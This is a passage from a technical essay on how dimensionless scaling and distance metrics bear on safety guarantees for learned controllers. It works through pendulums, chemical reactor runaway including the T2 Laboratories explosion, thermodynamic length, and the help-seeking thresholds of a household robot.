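The physicist Edgar Buckingham published a theorem in 1914 that gives the number of dimensionless quantities needed to describe a problem. If a physical law relates n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, we can rewrite it as a relation between n − k dimensionless products, called Π groups. The theorem holds because a physical law can't depend on the choice of units.

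The period P of a pendulum could depend on its length l, its mass m and gravity g. These four quantities involve three dimensions (mass, length and time), so they form one dimensionless group, P·lᵃ·mᵇ·gᶜ. Only m contains mass, so b = 0. The powers of time cancel if 1 − 2c = 0, and the powers of length cancel if a + c = 0. The group is therefore P·√(g/l). It must be constant because there is no other group for it to depend on, so the period is a constant times √(l/g) and the mass has no effect. *A linear-algebraic formulation of dimensional analysis with constraints* (2026) notes that the constant, 2π, comes only from solving the equation of motion. This result holds for small swings. For large ones, the greatest angle is a second dimensionless group, and the constant becomes a function of that angle.

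*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies the theorem to controllers. In its pendulum example, a motor swings the pendulum up, and the policy chooses a torque from the angle and angular velocity. Dividing a torque by mgl, the torque that holds the pendulum horizontal, makes it dimensionless. The context is the list of fixed parameters that affect the best policy, such as the mass, the length and the motor's torque limit. Girard proved that two systems with the same dimensionless context have the same best policy in dimensionless form.

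For example, one of Girard's pendulums is 1 m long with a torque limit of 5 N m, and another is 2 m long with a limit of 10 N m. Both weigh 1 kg, and both limits are half of mgl. A controller can use the shorter pendulum's policy on the longer one by multiplying the longer one's angular velocity by √2, looking up the torque, and doubling it. The penalty for position errors, which Girard expresses as a torque, must also be twice as large for the longer pendulum. If the two pendulums' dimensionless contexts differ, one policy gives no information about the other without further assumptions.

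### Two studies of learned controllers

Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, trained controllers on dimensionless states and actions from the start. They used a simulated pendulum and a simulated cartpole (a pole hinged to a moving cart). They trained each controller in a single context, with a length of 1 m and a mass of 1 kg for the pendulum or 0.1 kg for the cartpole. The baseline was the same learning method with ordinary units.

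They then changed the length and mass, nominally to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the training values, and ran 100 episodes per test. An episode counted as a success if the final velocities were within 0.05 of zero. The ordinary pendulum controller worked over a fair range of changes. The dimensionless one worked over a wider range, including masses up to 2.4 kg when the pendulum was shorter than 0.9 m. The gain was larger for the cartpole. The success measure depends only on velocity, so a pendulum hanging motionless would count as a success.

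The paper also prints the wrong formula for the scaled angular velocity, multiplying angular velocity by √(g/l) instead of √(l/g). The product has the unit 1/s² when it should have no unit, and doubling the length would shrink the scaled velocity when it should grow. The results don't show which formula the program used.

*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) rescales the inputs and outputs of trained policies without retraining them. The baseline, naive transfer, uses the original policy unchanged. The most complex of the three systems tested is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints.

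| System | Original context | Mass tested | Length tested | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | 1 kg, 2 m, 8 N m | 0.1 to 10 kg | 0.2 to 20 m | Torque limit, 0.8 to 80 N m |
| Physical pendulum | 1.07 kg, 0.37 m, 1.6 N m | 0.74 to 1.73 kg | 0.31 to 0.44 m | Torque limit, 0.93 to 3.1 N m |
| HalfCheetah | Standard runner | Half to double | Legs, half to double | Body length, half to double |

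The physical pendulum was a carbon tube with movable weights, and its policy came from 30,000 training steps in simulation. Two of the altered versions kept the torque limit at the original 0.41 of mgl, so they were similar to the original. In similar contexts, the rescaled policies lost no performance on any of the three systems. In dissimilar contexts, they were no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but they earned more reward than naive transfer over a wider range of contexts. Pascoa and colleagues show this in plots and give no summary numbers.

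Some changes made little difference to either method. A stronger motor did no harm because the policy never used the extra torque. Scaling by total mass, leg length and gravity could not correct for a change in HalfCheetah's body length. A long body was naturally stable, while a short one was more likely to flip over.

In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested a related task, predicting the motion of two pendulums joined by springs. On systems like those in training, the average relative error was 0.0061 with dimensionless inputs and 0.0055 with ordinary ones. When they multiplied every quantity containing kilograms by a factor between 3 and 7, the error was 0.0089 with dimensionless inputs and 0.367 with ordinary ones. When they drew masses, spring constants and lengths from a wider range, which also changed the dimensionless ratios, the error was 0.189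 with ordinary inputs and 0.044 with dimensionless ones, about seven times the dimensionless error on systems like those in training.

Exact similarity can also be hard to arrange. In *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025) moved a simulated cartpole controller from a 0.8 m pole to a 5 m pole in the middle of training, and had to make the cart 2.5 times as heavy to keep the friction group the same. The dimensionless version kept improving after the move, while the ordinary version practically had to start again. In a second simulation, they tuned a controller on a 43 g toy car and used it directly on a 1,500 kg car, on a scaled-up track.

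### Why the distance is still a choice

Once units are removed, a distance no longer depends on whether time is recorded in seconds or minutes. The Lipschitz constant of a probability also becomes a pure number, which similar machines can share. But products and powers of dimensionless numbers are dimensionless too, so there is more than one way to choose the coordinates. In *Data-driven dimensional analysis*, Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino (2017) note that the Buckingham Pi theorem neither selects a unique set of dimensionless groups nor measures their relative importance.

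Suppose one engineer describes a pendulum by its angle and its dimensionless speed w = θ̇·√(l/g), where θ̇ is the angular velocity. Another uses the angle and w²/2, the kinetic energy divided by mgl. Both descriptions are dimensionless, and for motion in one direction, either engineer can calculate the other's description from their own. The table compares two pairs of states at the lowest point of a frictionless one-metre pendulum.

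| Angular velocities | Dimensionless speeds | Distance using speed | Distance using energy | Greatest angle reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 and 1.57 rad/s | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 6° and 29° |
| 5.95 and 6.58 rad/s | 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 144° and over the top |

The second pair is closer in speed, but the first pair is closer in energy. If the hazard is going over the top, energy is the better coordinate, because the margin is 2 minus the dimensionless energy. If the hazard is hitting something too fast at the lowest point, speed may be better. As with the braking car, the useful coordinate depends on the hazard and the dynamics. Both choices occur in practice. Pascoa and colleagues use HalfCheetah's forward speed divided by √(l·g), while Charvet and colleagues square the cart's speed in an appendix.

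The choice of scales also changes the relative weights of angle and angular velocity. For Pascoa and colleagues' 2 m pendulum, multiplying by the time scale √(l/g) turns 1 rad/s into 0.45. Using √(ml²/τ_max), which is based on the motor's torque limit, gives 0.71 instead. A velocity difference of 1 rad/s is therefore smaller than an angle difference of 0.6 rad on the first scale and larger on the second. Both scales remove the units, as dividing by the range does, but none of these methods identifies which differences are dangerous.

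Pascoa and colleagues define the distance between two contexts as the Euclidean distance between their lists of dimensionless parameters. Two contexts are similar when this distance is zero, but a nonzero distance is hard to interpret. For the simulated pendulum, halving the torque limit changes its dimensionless value from 0.4 to 0.2, a distance of 0.2. Lengthening the ten-second episode by one second gives a distance of 2.2, eleven times as much, although the lower torque limit probably matters more to a controller that has to swing the pendulum up.

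Data can help to choose the dimensionless groups. Constantine and colleagues rank them by how strongly the result responds to each over a stated range of conditions. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, object that rescaling the inputs changes such a ranking. They instead use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It stays the same when a quantity is replaced by any invertible function of itself, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

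In one test, on heat flow in a fluid warmed from below, the method found the cube root of the Rayleigh number, the standard group for this problem. The number and its cube root carry the same information but give different distances. Rayleigh numbers of 1 million and 8 million differ by 7 million, as do 1,000 million and 1,007 million, but the cube roots differ by 100 in the first pair and only 2.3 in the second.

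### Constants missing from the list

The theorem applies only if the list of relevant quantities is complete and their dimensions are known. The controllers also need the current values of the context, such as the pendulum's length. Villar and colleagues show what happens when a constant is missing, using the light that a hot body emits. Without Planck's constant, the other quantities allow only one formula. It is accurate at long wavelengths, but for green light from a body at 5,800 K, about as hot as the Sun's surface, it is too high by a factor of about 29. Comparing the formula with measurements reveals the error, but the method can't discover the missing constant.

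For a pendulum, the missing constant may be air drag. *Topics in Applied Mathematics and Nonlinear Waves* (2019) adds damping as a new dimensional constant and repeats the analysis. *Analog Raychaudhuri equation in mechanics* (2021) measured a damping rate of 0.0031 per second for a 92 cm pendulum with a 71 g metal bob. At that rate, the swings take almost four minutes to shrink by half, so ignoring drag for a few seconds makes little difference for this pendulum.

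A cork ball of the same size weighs about 2 g. With the same drag, its swings would halve in about 6 s. *Dynamics of heavy and buoyant underwater pendulums* (2019) likewise found that for bobs much denser than the surrounding fluid, the decay time is proportional to the ratio of the two densities. Suppose a test shows that ten seconds after release, the cork bob no longer swings far enough to hit a nearby object. If the metal bob starts at the same angle and speed, the distance between the two states is zero in the drag-free description, so the certificate would cover the metal bob too. But after ten seconds the metal bob still has 97% of its original swing.

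Multiplying the damping rate by √(l/g) gives the missing dimensionless group, which is about 0.001 for metal and 0.034 for cork. Adding it to the state separates the two pendulums, just as adding the available braking separated a dry road from an icy one. However, the unweighted Euclidean distance between them is only 0.033, about the same as for a 2° difference in angle, so the engineer still has to decide how much weight to give a difference in drag.

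Charvet and colleagues leave friction out of their cartpole's context because they expect changes in friction to have little effect. Kir Hromatko and colleagues include it, but warn that unmodelled dynamics can still make exact similarity hard to achieve.

### Performance and catastrophic risk

Both 2025 studies of learned controllers measure how well a controller does its task, but neither bounds the risk of catastrophe. Pascoa and colleagues' reward penalizes angle and torque over the whole episode, with no separate term for irreversible harm. A policy can therefore earn more reward than naive transfer on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Charvet and colleagues' tests of 100 episodes can't rule out rare failures either, because even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. That is far above the one-in-a-million risk per step that was already too high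 for a long-running agent.

Exact similarity supports a safety guarantee. If the list of constants is complete and the controller is rescaled correctly, the second pendulum's motion is a scaled copy of the first's. So if the first never swings beyond 30° from a given start, neither does the second from the corresponding start. For systems that are only approximately similar, a guarantee also needs a bound on how fast the risk can rise as the contexts become less similar, and neither study provides one.

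Two pendulums can be exactly similar but pose different dangers to a person. The smallest pendulum in Pascoa and colleagues' simulated range has a mass of 100 g and a length of 0.2 m, and the largest has a mass of 10 kg and a length of 20 m. At a dimensionless speed of 1 at the lowest point, the small bob moves at 1.4 m/s with 0.1 J of energy, while the large one moves at 14 m/s with 1,000 J. If their torque limits and other parameters also match in dimensionless form, the two states are identical in the dimensionless description. A person in the pendulum's path stays the same size, so the list of quantities for a safety guarantee must also include a constant such as the impact energy that causes serious injury.

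## A chemical reactor: choosing a scale for temperature

A pendulum's length and the strength of gravity define a unit of time for its motion. The chemistry in a reactor similarly defines a unit of temperature, but the size of that unit depends on how hot the reactor already is. A change of one kelvin therefore doesn't always carry the same risk. Near a thermal runaway, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, a difference of half a kelvin can determine whether the reactor survives.

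### What one kelvin does to a reaction

The Arrhenius law gives the speed of many chemical reactions as

k = A · exp(−E/(RT)),

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, A is a constant, and E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need in order to react. The relative increase in speed per kelvin is the derivative of ln k, which is E/(RT²). For a reaction with E/R = 10,000 K, the speed grows at about 11% per kelvin at 300 K but only 2.8% per kelvin at 600 K. Inverting this quantity gives a natural unit of temperature, RT²/E, which is the rise that makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast. It is 9 K at 300 K and 36 K at 600 K.

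Taking logarithms of the Arrhenius law gives

ln k = ln A − (E/R) · (1/T),

which is a straight line in inverse temperature. In that coordinate, ln k has the same slope everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is simply E/R. Inverse temperature was a poor choice for the earlier machine, whose risk rose by a fixed amount per kelvin, but it suits a reaction rate.

However, it suits only one reaction at a time. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulates a reactor in which sodium reacts with methylcyclopentadiene and, at higher temperatures, with the solvent, diglyme. The activation energies are 128 and 800 kJ/mol, respectively. At 480 K, one extra kelvin speeds up the first reaction by about 7% and the second by about 52%. The logarithm of each rate is a straight line in inverse temperature, but the second line is more than six times as steep.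 An engineer who sets the scale from the first reaction will badly underestimate how much a rise in temperature speeds up the second.

### When heating outruns cooling

Nikolay Semenov worked out in the 1920s when a reaction runs away. His theory covers a well-stirred vessel whose walls stay at a constant temperature T₀, and it ignores the gradual consumption of the reactants. Let θ be the mixture's temperature above the walls, measured in the natural unit:

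θ = (T − T₀) · E/(RT₀²).

If the rise is small compared with T₀, the Arrhenius law says that the reaction produces heat in proportion to e^θ. The walls remove heat in proportion to θ. At a steady state the two are equal, which gives

θ = δ · e^θ.

The number δ compares heating with cooling. In the form that Cartwright gives in *Thermo-kinetic explosions* (2020), it is

δ = q·r₀·E/(χ·S·R·T₀²),

where q is the heat released per mole, r₀ is the reaction rate at the wall temperature, χ is the heat transfer coefficient, and S is the wall area per unit of volume. All the units cancel.

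Rearranging the steady-state equation gives δ = θ·e^(−θ). The right-hand side is largest at θ = 1, where it equals 1/e ≈ 0.368. If δ is larger than that, no steady state exists and the mixture keeps getting hotter. If δ is smaller, there are two steady states, and only the cooler one is stable. At a steady state, a small increase in θ raises heating by θ times as much as it raises cooling, so the mixture returns to that state only if θ is below 1.

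Differentiating the steady-state equation gives the slope

dθ/dδ = e^θ/(1 − θ),

which becomes infinite at θ = 1. The table shows how this happens for walls at 300 K and E/R = 10,000 K. Its last column uses a different coordinate, s = √(1/e − δ), the square root of the distance to the limit.

| δ | θ | Rise above the walls | Slope against δ | Slope against s (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
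| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.0 K | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 2.3 K | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 4.4 K | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.72 | 6.4 K | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.36 | 0.81 | 7.3 K | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.367 | 0.93 | 8.4 K | 38 | 2.2 |
| 1/e | 1 | 9.0 K | infinite | 2.3 |

Methods such as SafeOpt assume a Lipschitz constant L, but no finite L holds where the slope is infinite. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) illustrates such methods with a reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature. Suppose an engineer tests δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3 and treats θ = 1 as the safety limit. Between the two tests, θ rises by 0.23, so the estimated L is 2.3. The second test leaves a margin of 0.51, which appears to certify another 0.51/2.3 = 0.22, up to δ = 0.52, but runaway begins at δ = 0.368. Doubling L as a precaution still certifies settings up to δ = 0.41, which is also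 past runaway.

Using s removes the infinite slope. The slope never exceeds √(2e) ≈ 2.33, so the test at δ = 0.3 now correctly certifies settings up to 0.366, which is almost the whole stable range. As with the car's braking distance, the right coordinate comes from a model of the dynamics. The engineer has to know where the limit is and measure δ accurately. At δ = 0.35, a 5% loss of heat transfer, perhaps from dirt on the walls, is enough to cause a runaway. So is a rise in wall temperature of about 0.5 K if the walls are at 300 K, or about 2 K if they are at 600 K. A rule that accepts any wall temperature within 1 K of a tested one could therefore allow a runaway in the cooler reactor, even if it is safe in the hotter one.

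No smooth change of coordinates removes the jump in peak temperature at the limit. Suppose the reactants contain enough energy to heat the mixture by 200 K. Just below the limit, the mixture settles about 9 K above the wall temperature. Just above it, the mixture keeps heating until the reactants run out, and may peak nearly 200 K above the wall temperature. By the earlier argument about jumps, the peak temperature has no Lipschitz constant in any coordinate that keeps neighbouring states close together.

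Semenov's theory is an idealization, but *A prototype system for the hydrothermal oxidation of feces*, which uses it to analyse a small waste reactor, calls it a good approximation for various real systems even when some of its assumptions fail. The critical number also depends on how heat moves. If heat leaves only by conduction, Cartwright uses a related number that includes the size of the vessel, with critical values of 0.88 between two parallel plates, 2.00 in a cylinder and 3.32 in a sphere. The jump in temperature is not always sharp. In the simulations of *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells*, peak temperature rose only gradually across the limit when the reaction was not very sensitive to temperature.

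Reactors with a continuous flow of fresh material can fail in a way that the theory misses. Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, analysed a simulated nitroglycerine reactor. An earlier study had used Semenov's criteria to declare one of its steady states safe. Ball and Gray found that lowering the coolant temperature below 257 K, with the flow unchanged, makes the reactor's temperature oscillate, and some of the oscillations are dangerously large. Colder coolant slows the reaction, so unreacted material can accumulate and then react in a burst. A one-kelvin rise can therefore increase or decrease the risk in this reactor, depending on its state.

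### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four people, injured 32 and had the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kg) of TNT. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), concluded that the cooling failed while T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive.

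The first step of the process used sodium, methylcyclopentadiene and diglyme, the same ingredients as the simulated reactor described above. An operator heated the mixture to about 300°F (149°C), after which the mixture heated itself. At about 360°F (182°C), the operator normally turned on the cooling. This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm, the operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst.

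In laboratory tests of T2's recipe, the Board found a second, much more violent reaction, between the sodium and the diglyme, which began above 390°F (199°C), only 40°F (22 K) above the first step's normal temperature of 350°F. Given the simulated reactor's activation energies, that rise makes the first reaction about five times as fast and the second more than 20,000 times as fast. In the tests, the temperature rose by as much as 1,300°C per minute, or about 22 K per second.

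Temperature alone gave little warning, because every batch passed through 360°F. How fast it was rising was more informative. A mixture at 360°F reaches 390°F in ten minutes if it warms by 3°F per minute, and in two minutes if it warms by 15°F per minute. T2's control program used this rate to decide when to inject cooling water, but T2 had no backup water supply. To tell a normal batch at 360°F from Batch 175, the state would have to include the rate of rise or the available cooling, just as the braking car's state has to include the grip of the road.

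Pressure could also have given a warning, but T2 measured it against the wrong limit. The reactor's rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, was set at 400 psi (28 bar), a third below the vessel's rated limit of 600 psi. According to the Board, however, a relief device set at 400 psi probably could not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun, whatever the device's size. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have burst during the first reaction. The liquids would then have boiled off, carrying away heat and reactants before the second reaction could start.

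T2's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which needed no cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that volume and the same shape has 1/21 as much wall area per litre, so by Semenov's formula its δ is 21 times as large if nothing else changes. A harmless δ of 0.02 in the laboratory would become 0.42, which is beyond the limit. Temperature, pressure and concentration can be identical in the two vessels, and a distance based on those quantities would then be zero between them.

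The early production batches gave a clearer warning. Three of the first ten released heat unexpectedly, and T2 responded by changing the recipe and adding cooling. It later increased the batch size by a third, with no record of a new analysis. The laboratory tests had never gone above 380°F, ten degrees below the point where the second reaction starts, so no temperature scale fitted to those tests could have revealed that reaction.

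### Thermodynamic length

Physicists can use thermodynamic length to measure the distance between states of different temperature and pressure without choosing the weights by hand. Weinhold introduced a version in 1975 that uses the second derivatives of a system's internal energy, and Ruppeiner introduced one in 1979 that uses the second derivatives of its entropy. Salamon and Berry connected the length to wasted energy in 1983.

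Crooks (2007), in *Measuring thermodynamic length*, defines it through random fluctuations. A system in equilibrium with its surroundings constantly exchanges small amounts of energy with them, and its volume may fluctuate too. Each fluctuating quantity Xᵢ has a matching control parameter λᵢ. For energy it is 1/(k_B·T), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and for volume it is the pressure divided by k_B·T. The squared length of a small step is

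Σ gᵢⱼ · dλᵢ · dλⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is the covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, a measure of how strongly they fluctuate together. Each Xᵢ multiplied by its λᵢ is a pure number, so the units cancel. Adding up the lengths of the steps gives the length of a path, and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path.

For a change in temperature at constant volume, the variance of the energy is k_B·T²·C, where C is the heat capacity. The squared step works out as (C/k_B)·(dT/T)², so the length from T₁ to T₂ is

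√(C/k_B) · ln(T₂/T₁)

if C is constant. It roughly counts how many typical fluctuations separate the two states. For a litre of water, the distance from 300 K to 301 K is about 58 billion.

Thermodynamic length is the same in every coordinate system because its weights change along with the coordinates. If an engineer records ln T instead of T, the weight on a squared step changes from C/(k_B·T²) to C/k_B, and the steps change to compensate. Any metric has this property if the engineer converts it correctly. Thermodynamic length has the advantage that its weights come from measurable fluctuations, even for very different quantities. *The geometry of thermodynamic control* (Zulkowski, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) uses one such metric to combine the stiffness, position and inverse temperature of a trap that holds a single particle.

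Physics doesn't determine a single scale for temperature, though. Crooks describes the various definitions of thermodynamic length as essentially equivalent for large systems, but Weinhold's squared length differs from Ruppeiner's by a factor of the temperature, T. The table compares two 100 K steps for a system with constant volume and heat capacity.

| Scale | Length from 600 to 700 K, relative to 300 to 400 K |
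|---|---|
| Kelvins | 100% |
| Weinhold's length | 73% |
| Ruppeiner's and Crooks's length | 54% |
| Inverse temperature | 29% |

The Arrhenius law calls for the last of these scales, and neither thermodynamic version matches it.

What thermodynamic length does bound is the energy wasted in slow changes. In *Thermodynamic metrics and optimal paths*, Sivak and Crooks (2012) derived the rule

excess work ≥ (length)²/duration.

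Excess work is the work beyond what an infinitely slow change would need. In their version, each weight also includes a relaxation time, which is how long the fluctuations take to die away. Taking twice as long halves the minimum excess work. By Crooks's formula, heating a litre of water from 300 K to 330 K and cooling it again in ten well-chosen steps each way wastes about 1.2 kJ, compared with the 125 kJ needed to heat it. With a hundred steps, the waste is about 0.12 kJ. The rule holds only if the change is slow compared with the time the system needs to settle, a condition that *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) restates. A runaway reaction is too fast to meet this condition.

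Crooks notes that the metric varies smoothly except at phase transitions such as boiling. In Ruppeiner's version, the weight on a squared change in energy is 1/(C·T²), where C is the heat capacity. While water boils at constant pressure, added heat doesn't change its temperature, so C is effectively infinite and the change has zero length. A litre of boiling water is therefore at distance zero from the 1,600 litres of steam it becomes. This breaks the rule that only identical states are at distance zero, but it is correct as a measure of wasted energy, because very slow boiling wastes almost none.

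Including the relaxation time can have the opposite effect. *Thermodynamic geometry of minimum-dissipation driven barrier crossing* (Sivak and Crooks, 2016) models a machine pulling open a folded strand of nucleic acid. The weight peaks sharply at the boundary between the folded and unfolded states, so the least wasteful procedure slows down there. The metric doesn't identify either state as harmful, and the peak is just as high when the strand folds up again. This limits its use for safety, even though stretching the boundary between two regimes looks promising.

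Wasted energy is a poor measure of harm in general. If a tank of pressurized water had the same constant heat capacity as T2's mixture, the formula above would give the same length for heating either one from 350°F to 390°F, but only the mixture would explode. The theory also defines distances only between equilibrium states, and T2's mixture wasn't in equilibrium because the sodium had not yet reacted with the solvent.

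### How learning controllers scale temperature

Recent work on learning controllers for reactors mostly uses simpler scales. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a polymerization reactor, which joins small molecules into long chains. Its temperature had to stay within 2°C of a target. The controller learned a Gaussian process model from each completed batch and kept the predicted probability of breaking a limit low. After four batches, the tracking error was 83% lower than in the initial run.

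Tan and colleagues divide each input by its standard deviation in the data and then learn a length scale for it. The unit of temperature therefore depends on which temperatures the reactor has already visited. The model also assumes that a kelvin matters equally at every temperature, which is a reasonable approximation in a narrow band. For a reaction with E/R = 10,000 K, the extra heat output per kelvin grows by about a third between 358 K and 362 K. But at 400 K it is 13 times as large as at 360 K, and data from the narrow band provide little evidence of that increase.

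The simulated sodium reactor has a safety limit of 480 K. Its controller starts from an objective that penalizes squared deviations in temperature and concentration equally, so one kelvin counts as much as one unit of concentration. Two training runs with a standard learning algorithm exceeded the limit, one of them once and the other nine times. A third run, which started from a conventional linear controller, never exceeded it. The reactor normally operates at 475 K, and between that temperature and the limit the first reaction speeds up by a factor of 1.4 and the second by a factor of 8. Both temperatures are above the 472 K at which the second reaction began in the Chemical Safety Board's tests, so the limit would be too high for T2's mixture.

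Other studies use a fixed penalty. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) subtracts 1,000 points when the temperature error passes 50°C, which it treats as a runaway. For a reaction with E/R = 10,000 K, a rise from 350 K to 400 K makes the reaction 36 times as fast, so the penalty may arrive too late for the controller to act. A limit on the average penalty doesn't prohibit individual violations, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. If each violation carries a one-point penalty and the average may not exceed 0.01 per batch, the controller may exceed the maximum temperature once in every hundred batches.

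A better scale comes from asking what would happen if the cooling failed. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) limits both the actual temperature of a polymerization reactor and its adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature it would reach if all the unreacted monomer reacted without any cooling:

adiabatic temperature = T + (heat left in the monomer)/(heat capacity of the contents).

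Suppose each kilogram of monomer releases 800 kJ and the contents need 4,000 kJ to warm by one kelvin. Each kilogram of unreacted monomer then counts as 0.2 K. A reactor at 90°C with 100 kg of monomer has an adiabatic temperature of 110°C, the same as a reactor at 110°C with none. This conversion doesn't depend on units or on the range of the data, and it also reflects the build-up of unreacted material that makes colder coolant dangerous. But it includes only the reactions the engineer knows about. For T2's mixture, a calculation based on the first reaction alone would have left out the heat from the sodium and the solvent.

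## An agent in an open-ended world

At T2, the worst hazard was a reaction that the company's laboratory tests had never triggered. A careful chemist could still have looked for it, because the reactor held only a few known ingredients. A general household robot has no such short list, because it keeps encountering new objects. Some of them are dangerous in ways that depend on quantities the robot doesn't record, so its list of state variables is never complete.

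### Two opposite errors

Suppose the robot asks its owner for help whenever its state is more than 0.1 from every relevant state on record. It measures positions in metres and air pressure in pascals. Pressure falls by about 12 Pa per metre of height, so raising the sensor by 1 cm changes the reading by 0.12, which makes the state unfamiliar. Weather that changes the pressure by 100 Pa per hour also makes the state unfamiliar in under four seconds. The robot keeps asking how to pick up the same cup, although air pressure has no effect on the cup.

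A missing variable causes the opposite error. Suppose the owner has shown the robot how to add an acidic limescale remover to a bucket of water. The next day, an identical bucket in the same place holds the same volume of diluted bleach at the same temperature. If the robot records only position, volume and temperature, the distance between the two states is zero. Mixing the acid with bleach releases chlorine gas, which can kill people. Under local generalization, the loss can be at most L·0 = 0, but the true loss may be close to 1, so the assumption fails for every L. Changing the units or weights doesn't help, because the robot doesn't record what the bucket contains.

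Under Euclidean distance, adding a variable never brings two states closer together, so an engineer who adds variables to guard against hidden hazards makes more states look unfamiliar. The braking car clearly needed a variable for the road's grip, and the pendulum needed one for the air's drag. But in a house, the candidates include what is in every bottle, how old every battery is, and whether a child is standing behind the door. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes everything relevant, and list this among the limits of their result.

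### The price of many variables

In the mentor theorems, the robot asks more questions when the list of variables is longer. With n variables and T steps, the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If all hidden constants are 1, the robot asks on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps.

| Variables | Share of steps with a question, T = one million | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
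| 3 | 18% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 30 | 80% | 10⁶² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

At one step per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years, and 10²² steps take far longer than the age of the universe. The bound on additive regret contains the same factor, so with 100 variables it also barely improves. Plaut and colleagues call both final bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

The table counts only the random questions that train the default learner. The full query bound also includes the diameter of the set of visited states, raised to the power n. With n = 100 variables that each range from 0 to 1, the diameter can be as large as √100 = 10, and its 100th power is 10¹⁰⁰, so the bound allows a question at every step.

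A longer list also raises the familiarity threshold, which for a million steps is 0.87 with 100 variables. If the 97 extra variables never change, all distances stay the same, but the robot now treats positions up to 87 cm from a recorded one as familiar, when the limit used to be 3 cm. In the earlier example, the extra training reduces the default learner's mistakes from about 68 to about 15. But each mistake may now add 28 times as much regret, so the regret bound is about six times higher.

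Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They also cite two 2019 papers, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, whose results don't require a distance. Both papers assume a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. A house described by 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states.

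### When all distances look alike

Distance also becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. For two random points in an n-dimensional box with sides running from 0 to 1, the squared distance is a sum of n independent terms that average 1/6 each. The average of this sum grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The average distance is therefore about √(n/6), while its standard deviation stays near 0.24 for any n.

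Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 random states and enters a new one. If each state has three variables, the nearest recorded state is about 0.06 away and the farthest about 1.2, twenty times as far. With 100 variables, the nearest is about 3.3 away and the farthest about 4.8. With 10,000, the two distances differ by only about 4%.

If just one of the 100 variables matters, it has almost no effect on the distance. Moving it across its full range raises the typical distance from 4.06 to 4.18, which is less than the random variation from the other 99, so a threshold on this distance depends mostly on the variables that don't matter.

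Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* If the ratio of the distance's standard deviation to its average approaches zero as n grows, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. Independent variables with similar scales meet this condition, but many real data sets don't. If 100 sensors all respond to the same temperature, the distance behaves as it does for one variable. The result also doesn't apply when new states fall into tight clusters around recorded ones, as they may in a house where most things stay in place. A household robot's data probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and its builder can check by comparing the nearest and farthest distances in its records.

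### A distance made of consequences

So far every distance has compared what two states look like. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, instead compared what happens next. Two states are close under their bisimulation metric if every action costs about the same in both and leads to states that are again close. With costs in place of rewards, the distance satisfies

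d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |cost(s, a) − cost(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) ].

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, so later costs count less. W is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions of next states. It is the smallest total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where moving one unit from state u to state v adds d(u, v) to the total. Ferns and colleagues multiply the cost term by 1 − γ to keep distances below 1, which only changes the scale.

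The distance d appears on both sides of the formula, so a program computes it in rounds. It starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula to every pair of states in each round. With γ = 0.9, the error in every distance after 44 rounds is at most 1% of the largest possible distance.

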